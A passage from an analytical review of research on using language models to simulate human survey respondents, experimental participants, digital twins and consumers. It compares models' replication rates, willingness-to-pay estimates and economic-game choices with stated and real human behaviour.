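The larger projects' selection rules explicitly address behavioural measures. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas*, Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024) kept 45 of the 210 studies that the *Journal of Marketing* published between January 2023 and May 2024. A study had to be a true experiment with all its materials available, and it could not require physical actions or behavioural measures, such as eye-tracking or the monitoring of later real-life purchases.

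Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, likewise excluded behavioural observation and physiological measures. Their project uses psychology and management experiments from five leading journals. In Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Li recalls how they chose this material. The group had dismissed an earlier idea about questionnaires when he realised that "scenario-based experiments are fabricated". He reasoned that if the human respondents didn't need to have lived through the situation, perhaps an AI could take part too.

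A vignette also fits in a prompt. A human participant reads half a page about a rude manager and circles a number from 1 to 7, and a model can read the same half page and give a rating on the same scale. A prompt can only describe a week of supermarket purchases or the prospect of losing $5.

The studies these researchers removed are the ones in which a model could have matched what people say but not what they do. They had a good practical reason for removing them, and nothing suggests that they meant to favour stated answers.

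### Replication rates

Yeykelis and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to create 19,447 personas, matching the number of human participants in each study, and showed them the original texts, images and videos. The simulation reproduced 76% of 111 main effects, meaning the overall differences made by single treatments. The studies also tested 22 interaction effects, in which one factor changes the effect of another, for example if an apology calms customers only when it comes quickly. Including these lowered the success rate to 68%, which implies that only six or seven of the interactions were reproduced.

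Cui and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. In the first version of their paper, they repeated 154 experiments with GPT-4 and reproduced 76% of main effects and 47% of interactions. The final version covers 156 experiments and three models: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Depending on the model, 73% to 81% of main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions replicated.

These rates count only the effects that the human studies reported as significant. When the original study found no significant effect, the models produced one in 68% to 83% of cases. If no effect existed, a standard test would give a significant result about 5% of the time.

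One reason is the narrow spread of simulated answers. Researchers often express an effect in standard deviations:

d = (average with treatment − average without) / standard deviation

Suppose a treatment raises ratings by 0.3 points in both people and the model. If the human standard deviation is 1.5, the standardized effect d (the difference divided by the standard deviation) is 0.2, and an experiment with 100 people in each group would usually miss it. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, d is 0.6, and the same number of simulated participants would give a highly significant result. The simulated effect is then three times too large on the standardized scale, even though the difference in points is correct. Cui and colleagues found that the models' effects, on a similar scale, were two to three times as large as the human ones. In the GPT-4 version, the simulated estimates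 had narrower margins of error than the human ones in 97% of cases, and only 19% of the original effects fell within the simulated margins.

Li attributes this to human noise, since people's minds wander and a model's does not. On this view, some of the "false positives" could be real effects that the human studies were too small to detect. This would be more convincing if simulations showed no effect where very large human samples also show none. Wong and Maier, in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, a 2026 conference paper, offer a first check using Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychological findings on thousands of people. The simulated results agreed with Many Labs 2 for only 14% of the findings that had failed to replicate in people, and for 56% of those that had replicated. These figures are from the better of two methods, which gave the model personas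 with different demographic and psychological traits. Without personas, the agreement was 0% and 17%. The percentages come from a pilot and seem to rest on about 16 studies, so they could change a good deal.

The success rate also depends on the study's subject. In Cui and colleagues' GPT-4 analysis, the odds of replicating an effect were about 75% lower when the study involved race or ethnicity, and about 45% lower when it involved ethics. Li attributes this to the safeguards that companies build into models. The models tended to choose the ethically safe answer even when told to ignore social norms. This could make a simulation a less accurate guide to behaviour than a survey, because people already present themselves as more generous in questionnaires than they are in practice, and a model's own bias towards ethically safe answers would add to that error.

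One result bears indirectly on the difference between what people say and what they do. Human effects from studies on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites where people take surveys for small fees, were more likely to fall within GPT-4's margins than effects from other samples. Cui and colleagues suggest that people on these sites usually respond to hypothetical scenarios, much as a model does, while other samples may include people directly involved in the task. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because the two groups of studies differ in other ways and all of them are scenario experiments.

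Newer models haven't clearly solved these problems. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 classic studies, turning the laboratory tasks into text, and ran them on ten models with four kinds of persona prompt. They scored only hypotheses that later human research had supported. The estimated share of tests on which the simulation and the human study reached the same conclusion ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. A second measure compared effect sizes, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for unrelated results, and no combination of model and prompt exceeded 0.3.

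Those figures aren't comparable with Cui and colleagues' success rates, because the first measure also lowers the score when the human evidence is uncertain. Several of the models, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also the small versions in their families. More detailed personas improved results for some effects and worsened them for others.

### Seventy national survey experiments

The strongest results come from a project on American survey experiments. For their 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 70 experiments on nationally representative samples. All were preregistered, meaning the researchers who ran them recorded their plans before collecting data. *Nature* published the final version in 2026, with Ashwini Ashokkumar as lead author. It covers 469 effects and almost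 120,000 participants, or about 1,700 per experiment.

GPT-4 answered the survey questions in the role of many briefly described Americans, and the researchers used its answers to predict each real treatment effect.

In the working paper, the correlation between the effects GPT-4 predicted and the real effects was 0.85, which equalled or beat the accuracy of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that were still unpublished and so could not have been in GPT-4's training data. These unpublished experiments gave much better protection against memorised results than Aher and colleagues had. The published version confirmed that accuracy remained high for such studies, and it also found high correlations with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

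The correlation is much higher than the rank correlation of 0.46 that Cui and colleagues found between human and GPT-4 effect sizes. Part of the difference probably comes from the human data. An effect measured in 1,700 people contains less chance variation than one from a small laboratory study, and no model can predict chance variation.

The predicted effects correlated highly with the real ones but were too large. The working paper gives a scaling factor of 0.56, so when GPT-4 predicts that a message will raise support for a policy by 10 points, the best estimate is 5.6 points. Steve Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* version, describes GPT-4's predictions as about twice the real effects. He adds that a tool can correctly identify which of two messages works better and still be unreliable about how much better it works. Combining GPT-4's predictions with human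 forecasts gave better results than either alone. Accuracy was broadly similar across demographic groups, though somewhat higher for white and Republican samples.

According to the working paper, the archive contains only experiments with text as the stimulus and self-reports as the outcome. (The project's second archive, of very large studies that include field experiments, gave lower correlations.) In the *Nature* version, for example, the researchers tested for possible misuse by examining whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. An intention is a stated answer, and some people who report a weaker one will still get vaccinated when their doctor offers an appointment.

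The scaling factor has the same limit, because it adjusts the simulated effect (M) to match the stated one (S). At Poás, mentioning $10 instead of $2 raised stated donations by $3.79 and real ones by $0.86. If a model exaggerated the stated effect as much as GPT-4 did in the survey experiments, it would predict about $6.77. Multiplying by 0.56 would reduce that to $3.79, which is still more than four times the real effect.

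### What the original experiments recorded

The claim that researchers have mostly repeated hypothetical experiments holds for four of these five collections. But many of the original questions asked for an opinion or a judgement rather than an imagined choice, so there may be no real choice to compare the answers with.

| Collection | What people did in the originals | Real choices among the outcomes |
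|---|---|---|
| Aher and colleagues | Accepted or rejected offers, pressed switches, judged sentences, estimated quantities | In two of four experiments |
| Dillion and colleagues | Rated the morality of other people's acts | None |
| Yeykelis and colleagues | Answered questions about marketing messages | Behavioural measures excluded |
| Cui and colleagues | Answered questions about written scenarios | Behavioural observation excluded |
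| Hewitt and colleagues | Read a text and reported their own views or intentions | None |

The scores in the last four rows are good evidence that models reproduce S, especially the direction and ranking of treatment effects on it. They don't test R, because a model that had learned only what people say could have earned the same scores as one that had also learned what people do. In fields where people mostly do as they say, such as choices between money now and money later, a good simulation of S may well predict R too. The collections don't sort their experiments by how closely S matches R, so a single success rate covers cases where it is safe to infer R from S and cases where it isn't.

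### Predicting particular people

Simulated participants can match human averages even when few of them match the individuals they represent. Digital twins are meant to match individuals more closely, and one early result seemed to show that they could. Researchers built twins of more than 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews, and the twins reproduced these people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again.

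Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used an existing set of twins, each of which was GPT-4.1 given one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and asked the twins the same questions. Most of the outcomes were attitudes or intentions, such as willingness to share an article or the likelihood of applying for a job, so this study also compares M with S, person by person.

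| What the model knew | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question, but nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The person's full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. The twins score 0.748, but random answers score 0.629, and twins built from 14 demographic facts do as well as those built from hundreds of answers. The correlation measures whether people who score high on a question have twins who also score high. It is 0.197, which means the twins account for about 4% of the variation between people.

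The two measures can disagree. If one person answers 2 on a seven-point scale and another answers 4, twins that both answer 3 are each one point off, and the difference between the two people is lost. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are also each one point off, but they put the two people in the right order. The full set of answers mainly helped the twins get the order right. The earlier study had also reported higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that it computed them across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure by giving higher answers to the questions most people agree with.

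Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- *Insufficient individuation.* The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they stayed closer to those of the model without any personal data than to those of the people they represented.
- *Stereotyping.* Twins with a full set of answers still responded much like twins that had only the person's demographic facts.
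- *Representation bias.* Twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate political views.
- *Ideological bias.* They expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts did. They also accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive.
- *Hyper-rationality.* They tended to know the right answer to factual questions and to choose what a textbook would recommend.

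The last of these matters most for predicting choices, since many findings in behavioural economics are departures from textbook rationality. The twins did not show the attraction effect, in which an inferior third option makes a similar but better one more popular. The default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, was absent in a newly designed experiment but strong in a classic one that was probably described in the model's training data. A researcher who tried only the classic experiment would have concluded that the twins share this human tendency.

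Correlations were also lower on questions where one answer is more flattering than the others, and the twins seemed to lean towards that answer. People's own statements are least trustworthy on these questions.

Replacing the model didn't help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, and the highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. They also tried Centaur, which other researchers had trained on about 10 million human responses from psychological experiments, and it did worse than GPT-4.1.

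### Training a model on human answers

Another response is to train a model specifically to imitate people. A recent example is Chiron, which Ye, Huo and colleagues presented in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (November 2026). They report that its training and evaluation data include 1.4 million "behavioural decisions" and 78 social science experiments.

Most of these decisions are answers to questions. Nineteen of the 25 domains used to train individual prediction are personality and attitude surveys. In a typical task, the model sees some of a person's answers about family and work and predicts how justifiable the same person says cheating on taxes is, which doesn't show whether that person cheats. The other six domains use personal writing, such as posts on Reddit and Twitter. In the task built on blogs, the model might predict a writer's favourite weekend activity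 from other things the writer has said, so the target is again a self-description.

The 78 scenario-based experiments come from the same five journals as Cui and colleagues' collection. Individual responses were rarely public, so Ye and colleagues generated virtual respondents whose answers reproduce the published averages, standard deviations and treatment effects. They trained Chiron on 63 of the experiments and kept 15 for testing.

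Chiron is a clear advance in simulating S. It got the direction right for 38 of 42 effects in the test experiments. Its average error in effect size, measured across 25 effects, was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for the leading general models. One would expect errors as large as the general models' when simulated answers hardly vary, and much of Chiron's gain probably comes from giving its virtual respondents' answers a realistic spread.

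Individual prediction improved less. Chiron correctly predicted 50% of people's withheld answers, compared with 39% to 42% for the general models. Ye and colleagues also excluded four domains from the training for individual prediction to see whether the model could handle new kinds of behaviour. All four are questionnaires on subjects such as personality, manipulativeness and career interests.

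## Simulated answers to willingness-to-pay and choice surveys

Surveys about money show more clearly than rating scales whether a simulation gets the level of people's answers right, because a rating on a seven-point scale can be wrong by at most six points, while the error in a price has no such limit. In most of these surveys, people vote on a tax or choose between products, and an analyst estimates a price from the pattern of their answers.

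### From votes to a price

Suppose a survey asks households whether they would vote for cleaner rivers if it raised their taxes by t dollars a year, and different households see different amounts. The share voting yes should fall as t rises. The usual way to describe that fall is a logit curve:

Pr(yes | t) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(α − βt))]

Here α sets how much support the policy would have if it were free, and β sets how quickly support drops with each extra dollar. Half the households vote yes when α − βt is zero, so the median willingness to pay is α/β.

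If 73% vote yes at $250 and 27% at $750, the log odds of a yes vote are about 1 and −1. They fall by 2 over $500, so β is 2/500 = 0.004. Then α is 1 + 0.004 × 250 = 2, and the median willingness to pay is 2/0.004, or $500.

The method is reliable only if the share voting yes falls clearly as the price rises. If 90% vote yes at $20 and 87% still do at $3,000, the same arithmetic gives a median of about $22,000 a year, far more than anyone was asked about. The figure is so large only because the slope, β, is close to zero.

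### Six models advise a household on cleaner rivers

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six language models a published survey of this kind. Vossler and others had designed it for households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins, who voted on policies that would improve water quality and add an annual tax for five years. The votes were advisory and no household had to pay, so the human benchmark is S.

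Each of the nine scenarios combined one of three improvements in water quality with one of three regions: the household's own watershed, another watershed of the same size, or the whole study region, which is about 25 times larger and includes the home. The survey grades water from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded). A policy could raise every area by one level, or bring every area up to at least Level 3 or at least Level 2. Alexander and Kling posed each scenario with every combination of ten taxes, from $20 to $3,000, and three household incomes, and drew ten votes for each combination. That makes 2,700 votes per model and 16,200 across all models.

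The models voted as advisers to a four-person household rather than as respondents. Alexander and Kling chose this role because an adviser who recommends paying less for a larger clean-up has made an error, whereas a person who would pay less for it may just have reached the limits of their attention. However, this means that any comparison with the human figures is between advice and votes, and some of the difference may come from the change of role.

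Economic theory predicts that support should fall as the tax rises, and two of the older models failed this test. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round votes, including those at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the watershed was somewhere else, but voted yes at almost any tax when it was the household's own. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, produced downward-sloping demand curves, with support falling to 0% and 8%, respectively, at the highest tax. Alexander and Kling didn't swap the order of "yes" and "no" in the prompt, so a bias towards one of the two words could explain some of the flat curves.

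The other predictions concern what the household gets and what it can afford. Raising water quality to Level 2 includes all the improvements of Level 3, so it should be worth at least as much. A watershed that doesn't contain the home should be worth less than one that does, and the whole region should be worth no less than the home watershed inside it. Richer households should pay more. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed all of these tests that could be scored. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region below the home watershed in five of eight comparisons. Many of the passes were easy, because if a model still answers yes at $3,000 in both scenarios, its answers can't contradict the prediction.

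The table gives the newest models' values, in dollars a year, for six of the nine scenarios at an income of $75,000.

| Improvement and region | People | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level, home watershed | 316 | 1,155 | 1,623 |
| One level, other watershed | 165 | 462 | 925 |
| One level, whole region | 300 | 1,463 | 2,066 |
| At least Level 3, home watershed | 217 | 1,220 | 1,184 |
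| At least Level 3, other watershed | 95 | 485 | 541 |
| At least Level 3, whole region | 207 | 1,058 | 1,747 |

Over all nine scenarios, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human means and Terra's about six times. The comparison is approximate because the human figures are in 2021 dollars and average over watersheds of different sizes, but neither problem could plausibly produce a factor of four. Sonnet 5's ratio ranged from 2.8 to 5.6 across scenarios, so dividing all its values by a single number would not reproduce the human ones. It did better at ordering the policies, with a correlation of about 0.9 between its nine values and the human ones.

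The form of the question also made a large difference. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked the four older models to name the highest tax the household should accept. Haiku, which accepted every tax in the referendum, gave median answers between $575 and $1,650, even though the household in this round was richer. Its answers were 2.8 times as high when it could reason first as when it replied with only a number.

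### Toothpaste, laptops and hotel rooms

Companies use choice experiments, which marketers call conjoint surveys, to estimate how much customers would pay for product features. *Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2025) ran such surveys on language models and compared the results with two kinds of human benchmark, one with real stakes and one without.

*Debunking Misinformation in Advertising* (Fong, Guo and Rao, 2021) provided a benchmark with real stakes. Participants chose among toothpastes or deodorants and had a 1-in-20 chance of winning $10, from which they bought a product they had chosen and kept the change. Because any choice might count, this is one of the few cases where researchers have compared simulated willingness to pay with revealed preferences. Participants valued fluoride in toothpaste at $3.27. Simulated answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, whose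 training data ended too early to include these results, implied a value of $3.40. For deodorant without aluminium, participants would pay an extra $1.97, compared with $0.91 in the simulation.

The match on fluoride didn't hold in later tests. When Brand and colleagues put the same toothpaste questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, its figure was $4.42. They then ran a new human survey that added flavours to the list of features. Participants said which product they preferred and whether they were interested in buying it, so this benchmark is S. People valued fluoride at $2.60, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure rose to $8.20. Adding flavours changed the model's figure far more than the human one.

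GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates were less accurate for new features. It valued pancake-flavoured toothpaste above mint, while people would have wanted about $7 off to accept it. It also valued a projector built into a laptop at $1,074, nearly three times the human figure. GPT-4o's estimate for the projector, about $333, was close to the human one. Further training on a human survey about ordinary toothpaste corrected the sign of the pancake estimate, and training on one about ordinary laptops corrected the size of the projector estimate. But training on the laptop survey made most of the estimates for tablets worse, even though the two products share the same features. In the April 2026 revision of their paper, Brand and colleagues describe the models' estimates as "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed", and recommend them as a supplement to human studies. *Large Language Models for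 Market Research* also found that simulated choices were too biased to simply add to human ones, though they could help when used with a statistical correction.

Models' choices can also rank features in a different order from people's. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose hotel rooms on a user's behalf. They compared the prices these choices implied for room features with those from a survey in which people chose between descriptions of rooms at a Hong Kong hotel. They wanted to learn how an AI travel agent would choose, so they treat the human figures as a reference point, not as the right answer. People valued a harbour view at HK$771 and club access at HK$437, while GPT-4o's choices implied HK$116 for the view and HK$1,349 for the club. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 also put the club first.

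Human surveys tend to get trade-offs between features roughly right even when they overstate how many people will buy. Here the models got the trade-off wrong, partly because of the length of the text. The prompt described the club's breakfasts and evening cocktails, and when Reusens and colleagues cut that description, Llama's figure for the club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864.

All three projects also found that models exaggerate how much people's finances affect their choices. In the laptop survey, people earning under $50,000 and people earning over $150,000 valued an extra gigabyte of memory almost equally, at $17.80 and $19.40. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave −$4.40 for the poorer group and $99.60 for the richer one. In the water survey, a 10% rise in income raised the newest models' values by 10% to 22%, while in human studies the increase is usually well under 10%. When the hotel prompt described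 the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. For a business traveller whose company was paying, its choices implied that club access was worth HK$92,562 a night, although no room in the experiment cost more than HK$3,200. These models seem to respond to a short description of a person by acting out a stereotype.

A simulated shopper may respond more to a prompt's wording and layout than to its prices. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2026) asked four open-weight models to choose between a slow flight for $200 and a fast one for $350. Inserting five blank lines after the question cut one model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593. Mohammadi then estimated how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer. Across 16 versions of the flight question, the prices and travel times typically accounted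 for between 9% and 38% of the total contribution, depending on the model. The rest came from text such as labels, connecting words and the instruction to answer with a letter. Repeating the same question would not reveal the problem, because the model's probabilities change only when the text does.

### Waiting, heating and politics

Choices between money now and money later should be an easier case, since people answer them much the same way whether or not the money is real. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that they were survey participants paid in tokens, and offered them 1,000 tokens in a month or a larger amount later. GPT-3.5 chose the later reward about as often when waiting earned 5% a year as when it earned 200%. GPT-4 responded to the interest rate but discounted later rewards very steeply. With rewards in dollars, its choices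 implied a discount rate of 119% a year, compared with 4% to 30% in earlier human studies that used dollars. At those rates, $100 in a year is worth about $46 today to the simulated participant and between $77 and $96 to a person.

Goli and Singh don't sort their human benchmarks by whether participants received the money. This hardly affects their conclusion, because the gap between GPT-4 and people is many times larger than any known gap between people's stated and real choices about delay. Asking GPT-4 to reason before it answered raised the share of later rewards it chose from 16% to 34.5%, but it was still less patient than people.

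*Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025) tested whether models could predict individual respondents' choices about home heating. It used an unpublished British survey, so no model could have memorised it. The 561 respondents each made six hypothetical choices between a gas boiler, a hydrogen-ready boiler and a heat pump, six about insulating their homes, and six about who would own the equipment. The models predicted the sixth choice in each set.

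DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, was right 47% of the time when given little more than the property's age and size, and 77% of the time when also given the person's first five choices. Random guessing would score 33%, and a conventional statistical model scored 60%. The other three models, which were older or smaller, scored no higher than about 50%. Giving the models the person's stated values and attitudes, such as their concern for the environment, instead of their earlier choices made all four less accurate than giving them nothing extra. Mistral's accuracy fell from 41% to 27%, which is worse than guessing.

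The models also chose gas boilers and uninsulated homes too rarely. Wang and colleagues suspect that training steers the models towards socially approved answers, and note that human respondents also favour such answers in surveys like this one. If so, the models add their own bias towards green options to the bias already in the human answers, and comparing the two can detect only what the models added.

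Most of these models are old, but the difficulty extends beyond consumer goods and beyond one laboratory. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, September 2026) repeated six published political conjoint studies on subjects such as immigration, housing and female candidates. It used five affordable models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gave each simulated participant one real respondent's demographic details and the same choices. The human answers were survey choices with no payment attached. Many of these questions have no obvious paid version, since a respondent can't personally admit an immigrant or elect a president.

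The models often got the direction of an effect right, such as whether a given trait made an immigrant more or less likely to be chosen. But their typical error in the size of an effect often exceeded five percentage points, about the size of a typical effect in well-known studies of this kind. None of the models met the researchers' standard for predicting individual choices, and switching models often changed the results by more than sampling error would.

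All five models did match how often people chose each feature in every study, but this test is easier to pass than it sounds. If the candidates' sexes are randomly assigned, a respondent who ignores sex chooses a woman 50% of the time, while one who always prefers women does so only 75% of the time, because both candidates are men in a quarter of the pairs. The difference between these two respondents is still within the distance that Hung and colleagues allowed between the human and simulated distributions.

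### Coherence without a payment to check against

Alexander and Kling borrow their tests from survey economics, where researchers have long had to judge answers without knowing the true value. Some tests check whether answers change as theory predicts, and others check whether different ways of asking a question produce consistent answers. Alexander and Kling state that a model can pass these tests with answers that are coherent but wrong.

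The theoretical tests check only the order of a model's values, so they cannot show whether those values are four times too high. Suppose an adviser recommends any tax below 2% of income for the home watershed and below 1% for a more distant one. The adviser's support falls as the tax rises, grows with income and shrinks with distance, as theory requires. On an income of $75,000, the limit for the home watershed is $1,500. If the percentages were 4% and 2%, the limit would be $3,000 and the adviser would pass the same tests, because multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged.

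Coherent answers don't necessarily resemble people's answers either. In the human survey, people valued a one-level improvement at $300 for the whole region and $316 for their home watershed alone. The difference is within the margin of error, but people clearly weren't willing to pay much more for 25 times the area. Terra's value was 27% higher for the region, which may be better advice but is a further error as a prediction of what people say.

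A test of criterion validity could settle whether simulated willingness to pay is at the right level. For people, this test compares stated values with actual payments, but a language model has no money to pay with. Alexander and Kling suggest that the closest counterpart is whether a model acts as it says when it works as an agent, for example when it books a hotel room after advising on one. That test would be valuable for anyone who lets a model spend their money, but it would only show whether the model is consistent with itself, and a model could consistently value things at four times what people would pay.

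Testing whether simulated values predict human payments requires data on payments made by people, not by the model. Fong and colleagues' toothpaste buyers provide such a benchmark. The water survey can't, because no one has sold cleaner rivers to these households individually.

### How the errors multiply

When a simulation is checked only against a survey, its distance from real behaviour has two parts. Let h be the ratio of stated to real payments and k the ratio of the model's figure to the stated one:

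h = S / R

k = M / S

M / R = h × k

The comparison with the survey measures k but not h. For a one-level improvement in the home watershed, k is 3.7 (1,155/316) for Sonnet 5 and 5.1 for Terra. The table shows the results if h is assumed to be 1 (no hypothetical bias), 1.35 (the median ratio in the analysis by Murphy and colleagues) or 3.1 (the ratio at Poás). The last two values come from other studies because nobody has measured h for this survey.

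| If h is | Real payment (R) | Sonnet 5's figure is too high by a factor of | Terra's figure is too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $316 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 1.35 | $234 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 3.1 | $102 | 11.3 | 15.9 |

If h and k are the same for every policy, the ranking stays the same, but the difference between any two policies is also inflated by a factor of hk. The ranking can change when k varies from one feature to the next. In GPT-4o's answers about hotel rooms, k was about 0.15 for the view and 3.1 for the club, which was enough to reverse their order.

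The two errors can also cancel. Drivers and commuters often understate what they would pay to save time, so h can be below 1. If people state 70% of the real value and a model exaggerates their statements by 43%, its figure will match the real value by luck. The toothpaste figures hint at a partial cancellation. People who only stated an interest valued fluoride at $2.60, while those who might really have to buy the toothpaste valued it at $3.27. The two samples answered different surveys more than three years apart, so the ratio of 0.8 is only a rough guide to h. If it is right, GPT-3.5 Turbo's $8.20 was 3.2 times what people said they would pay and 2.5 times what they would really pay, so checking the model against the survey alone would have overstated its error in predicting real purchases.

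## Simulations of experiments with real money or effort at stake

The toothpaste buyers were unusual because their choices could cost them money. Economic games provide far more such choices, since experimenters normally pay players according to what they decide. Researchers can then compare a model's answers directly with the choices people made for real money, without relying on a survey.

### How much giving GPT-4 predicts

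In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say, so the first player doesn't have to guess how the other will respond. A first player who cares only about money keeps all of it.

In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol gave GPT-4 the instructions for 108 dictator games played in 12 countries. For each game, they asked it to forecast how 1,000 people in the country where it was played would choose.

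In the 94 games with standard rules, people gave away 30.6% of the money on average. GPT-4's forecasts averaged 42.4% and were too high in 74 of the games. An earlier review of 616 dictator games had found average giving of 28.3%. Using that number as the forecast would have missed the overall average by about 2 percentage points, while GPT-4 missed it by 12.

For 41 of the games, the researchers also had the full spread of human choices.

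| Choice | People | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Give half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Give everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted where the three peaks would be but greatly overestimated how many people would give everything away. That overestimate alone would raise average giving by 13 percentage points.

In six further games, which differed in a single verb, players could only keep everything or give everything. When the instructions used the verb "boost" for helping the other player, 5% of people chose the generous option. When the selfish option was to "steal", 29% did. GPT-4 forecast 37% and 55%. It predicted the direction of the difference correctly and its size fairly closely (18 percentage points instead of 24), but its forecast for "boost" was about seven times the actual rate. It also missed most of the smaller differences between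 verbs.

Capraro and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between experiments published before and after 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. The error is in the same direction as the hypothetical bias at Poás. But the study includes no matching hypothetical games, so it can't show whether 42.4% is close to what people would *say* they would give.

### When the model is the player

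Most other research on models and economic games has the model play for itself rather than imitate a particular person, so it is weaker evidence about how a model predicts people will behave. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, collected fifteen such studies and found that models usually split money more evenly than people do and cooperate more. Teo could extract the size of only one of these differences, in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%.

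One exception was a study in which Llama 3 cooperated less than people. In another, models with stronger reasoning moved towards the game-theoretic solution and away from the human average. Teo worked largely from abstracts, and two of the fifteen studies had no human players.

Teo's explanation is that a model retrieves the textbook solution to a game, while people depart from it because their ability to calculate is limited. This could account for some of the results, but not the clearest ones. In the textbook solutions, a self-interested player defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and gives nothing in a dictator game, so a model that reproduced them would look less generous than people.

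In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o gave away $50 in every run when it played the dictator with $100. As the responder in the Ultimatum Game, it was willing to accept as little as $1 in every run. Human players gave less as dictators and demanded more as responders. A player interested only in money would also have accepted $1 but would never have given away $50, so GPT-4o's choices look more like those of an exceptionally accommodating person.

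DeepSeek-V3 and a small Qwen model also gave more than people did in the dictator game. In the public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone, DeepSeek paid in more than people and Qwen paid in less. The human choices came from MobLab, which is mainly a classroom platform, so some of them may have been made without real money at stake.

GPT-4o nevertheless passed a kind of Turing test in every game. The test compares one choice drawn from the model with one drawn from a human player to see which is more likely to come from a human. A model can do well by always making a common choice. On a scale adjusted for the size of each game, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's choices was 0.054, compared with 0.231 for people.

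GPT-4 clearly overestimated how generous people are, and several models, when playing as themselves, divide money more generously than people do. This pattern doesn't hold for every game or model.

### Payment in the prompt

Researchers have no settled practice for telling a model about payment. Of 12 published experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed, four mentioned a hypothetical payment, six did not, and two mentioned it only for some tasks.

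One study tested whether the payment rule matters by giving four models a budgeting task with 25 rounds. In each round, the model divided 100 points between two investments, or between itself and another player, at exchange rates that kept changing. An index from 0 to 1 measured how well the 25 choices fitted a single set of preferences. Removing the payment rule made almost no difference, though GPT-4o's index fell by a statistically significant 0.004 in the investment task. Multiplying the stakes by 10, 100 and 1,000 lowered the index only for Qwen, from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802 in the investment task. One might expect a person to take more care with more money at stake, but Qwen may have handled the larger numbers badly.

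This index measures consistency, not generosity. A player who always keeps everything scores 1, as does one who always gives everything away. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether mentioning real money makes simulated participants less generous, as real money made the tourists at Poás. The investment prompts also differed in more than payment. The version with payment told the model to "maximize your payoff", while the version without it asked for the solutions "you like most".

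Instructions to maximise are common in simulations of business decisions. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) repeated nine laboratory experiments on tasks such as ordering stock and setting auction prices. In one, the player sells widgets for 25 days and is told that the final balance will determine a bonus. The prompts also give the model a role, such as manager, whose aim is to make as much profit as possible.

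The best two of eleven models, both large versions of Qwen, reproduced the published effects in seven of the nine experiments, although the distribution of the models' choices often differed from that of people's choices. The models had more difficulty with experiments in which several players interact. No model reproduced both effects in a queueing experiment where a long wait suggests that earlier, better-informed customers liked the product, and no queue suggests that they didn't.

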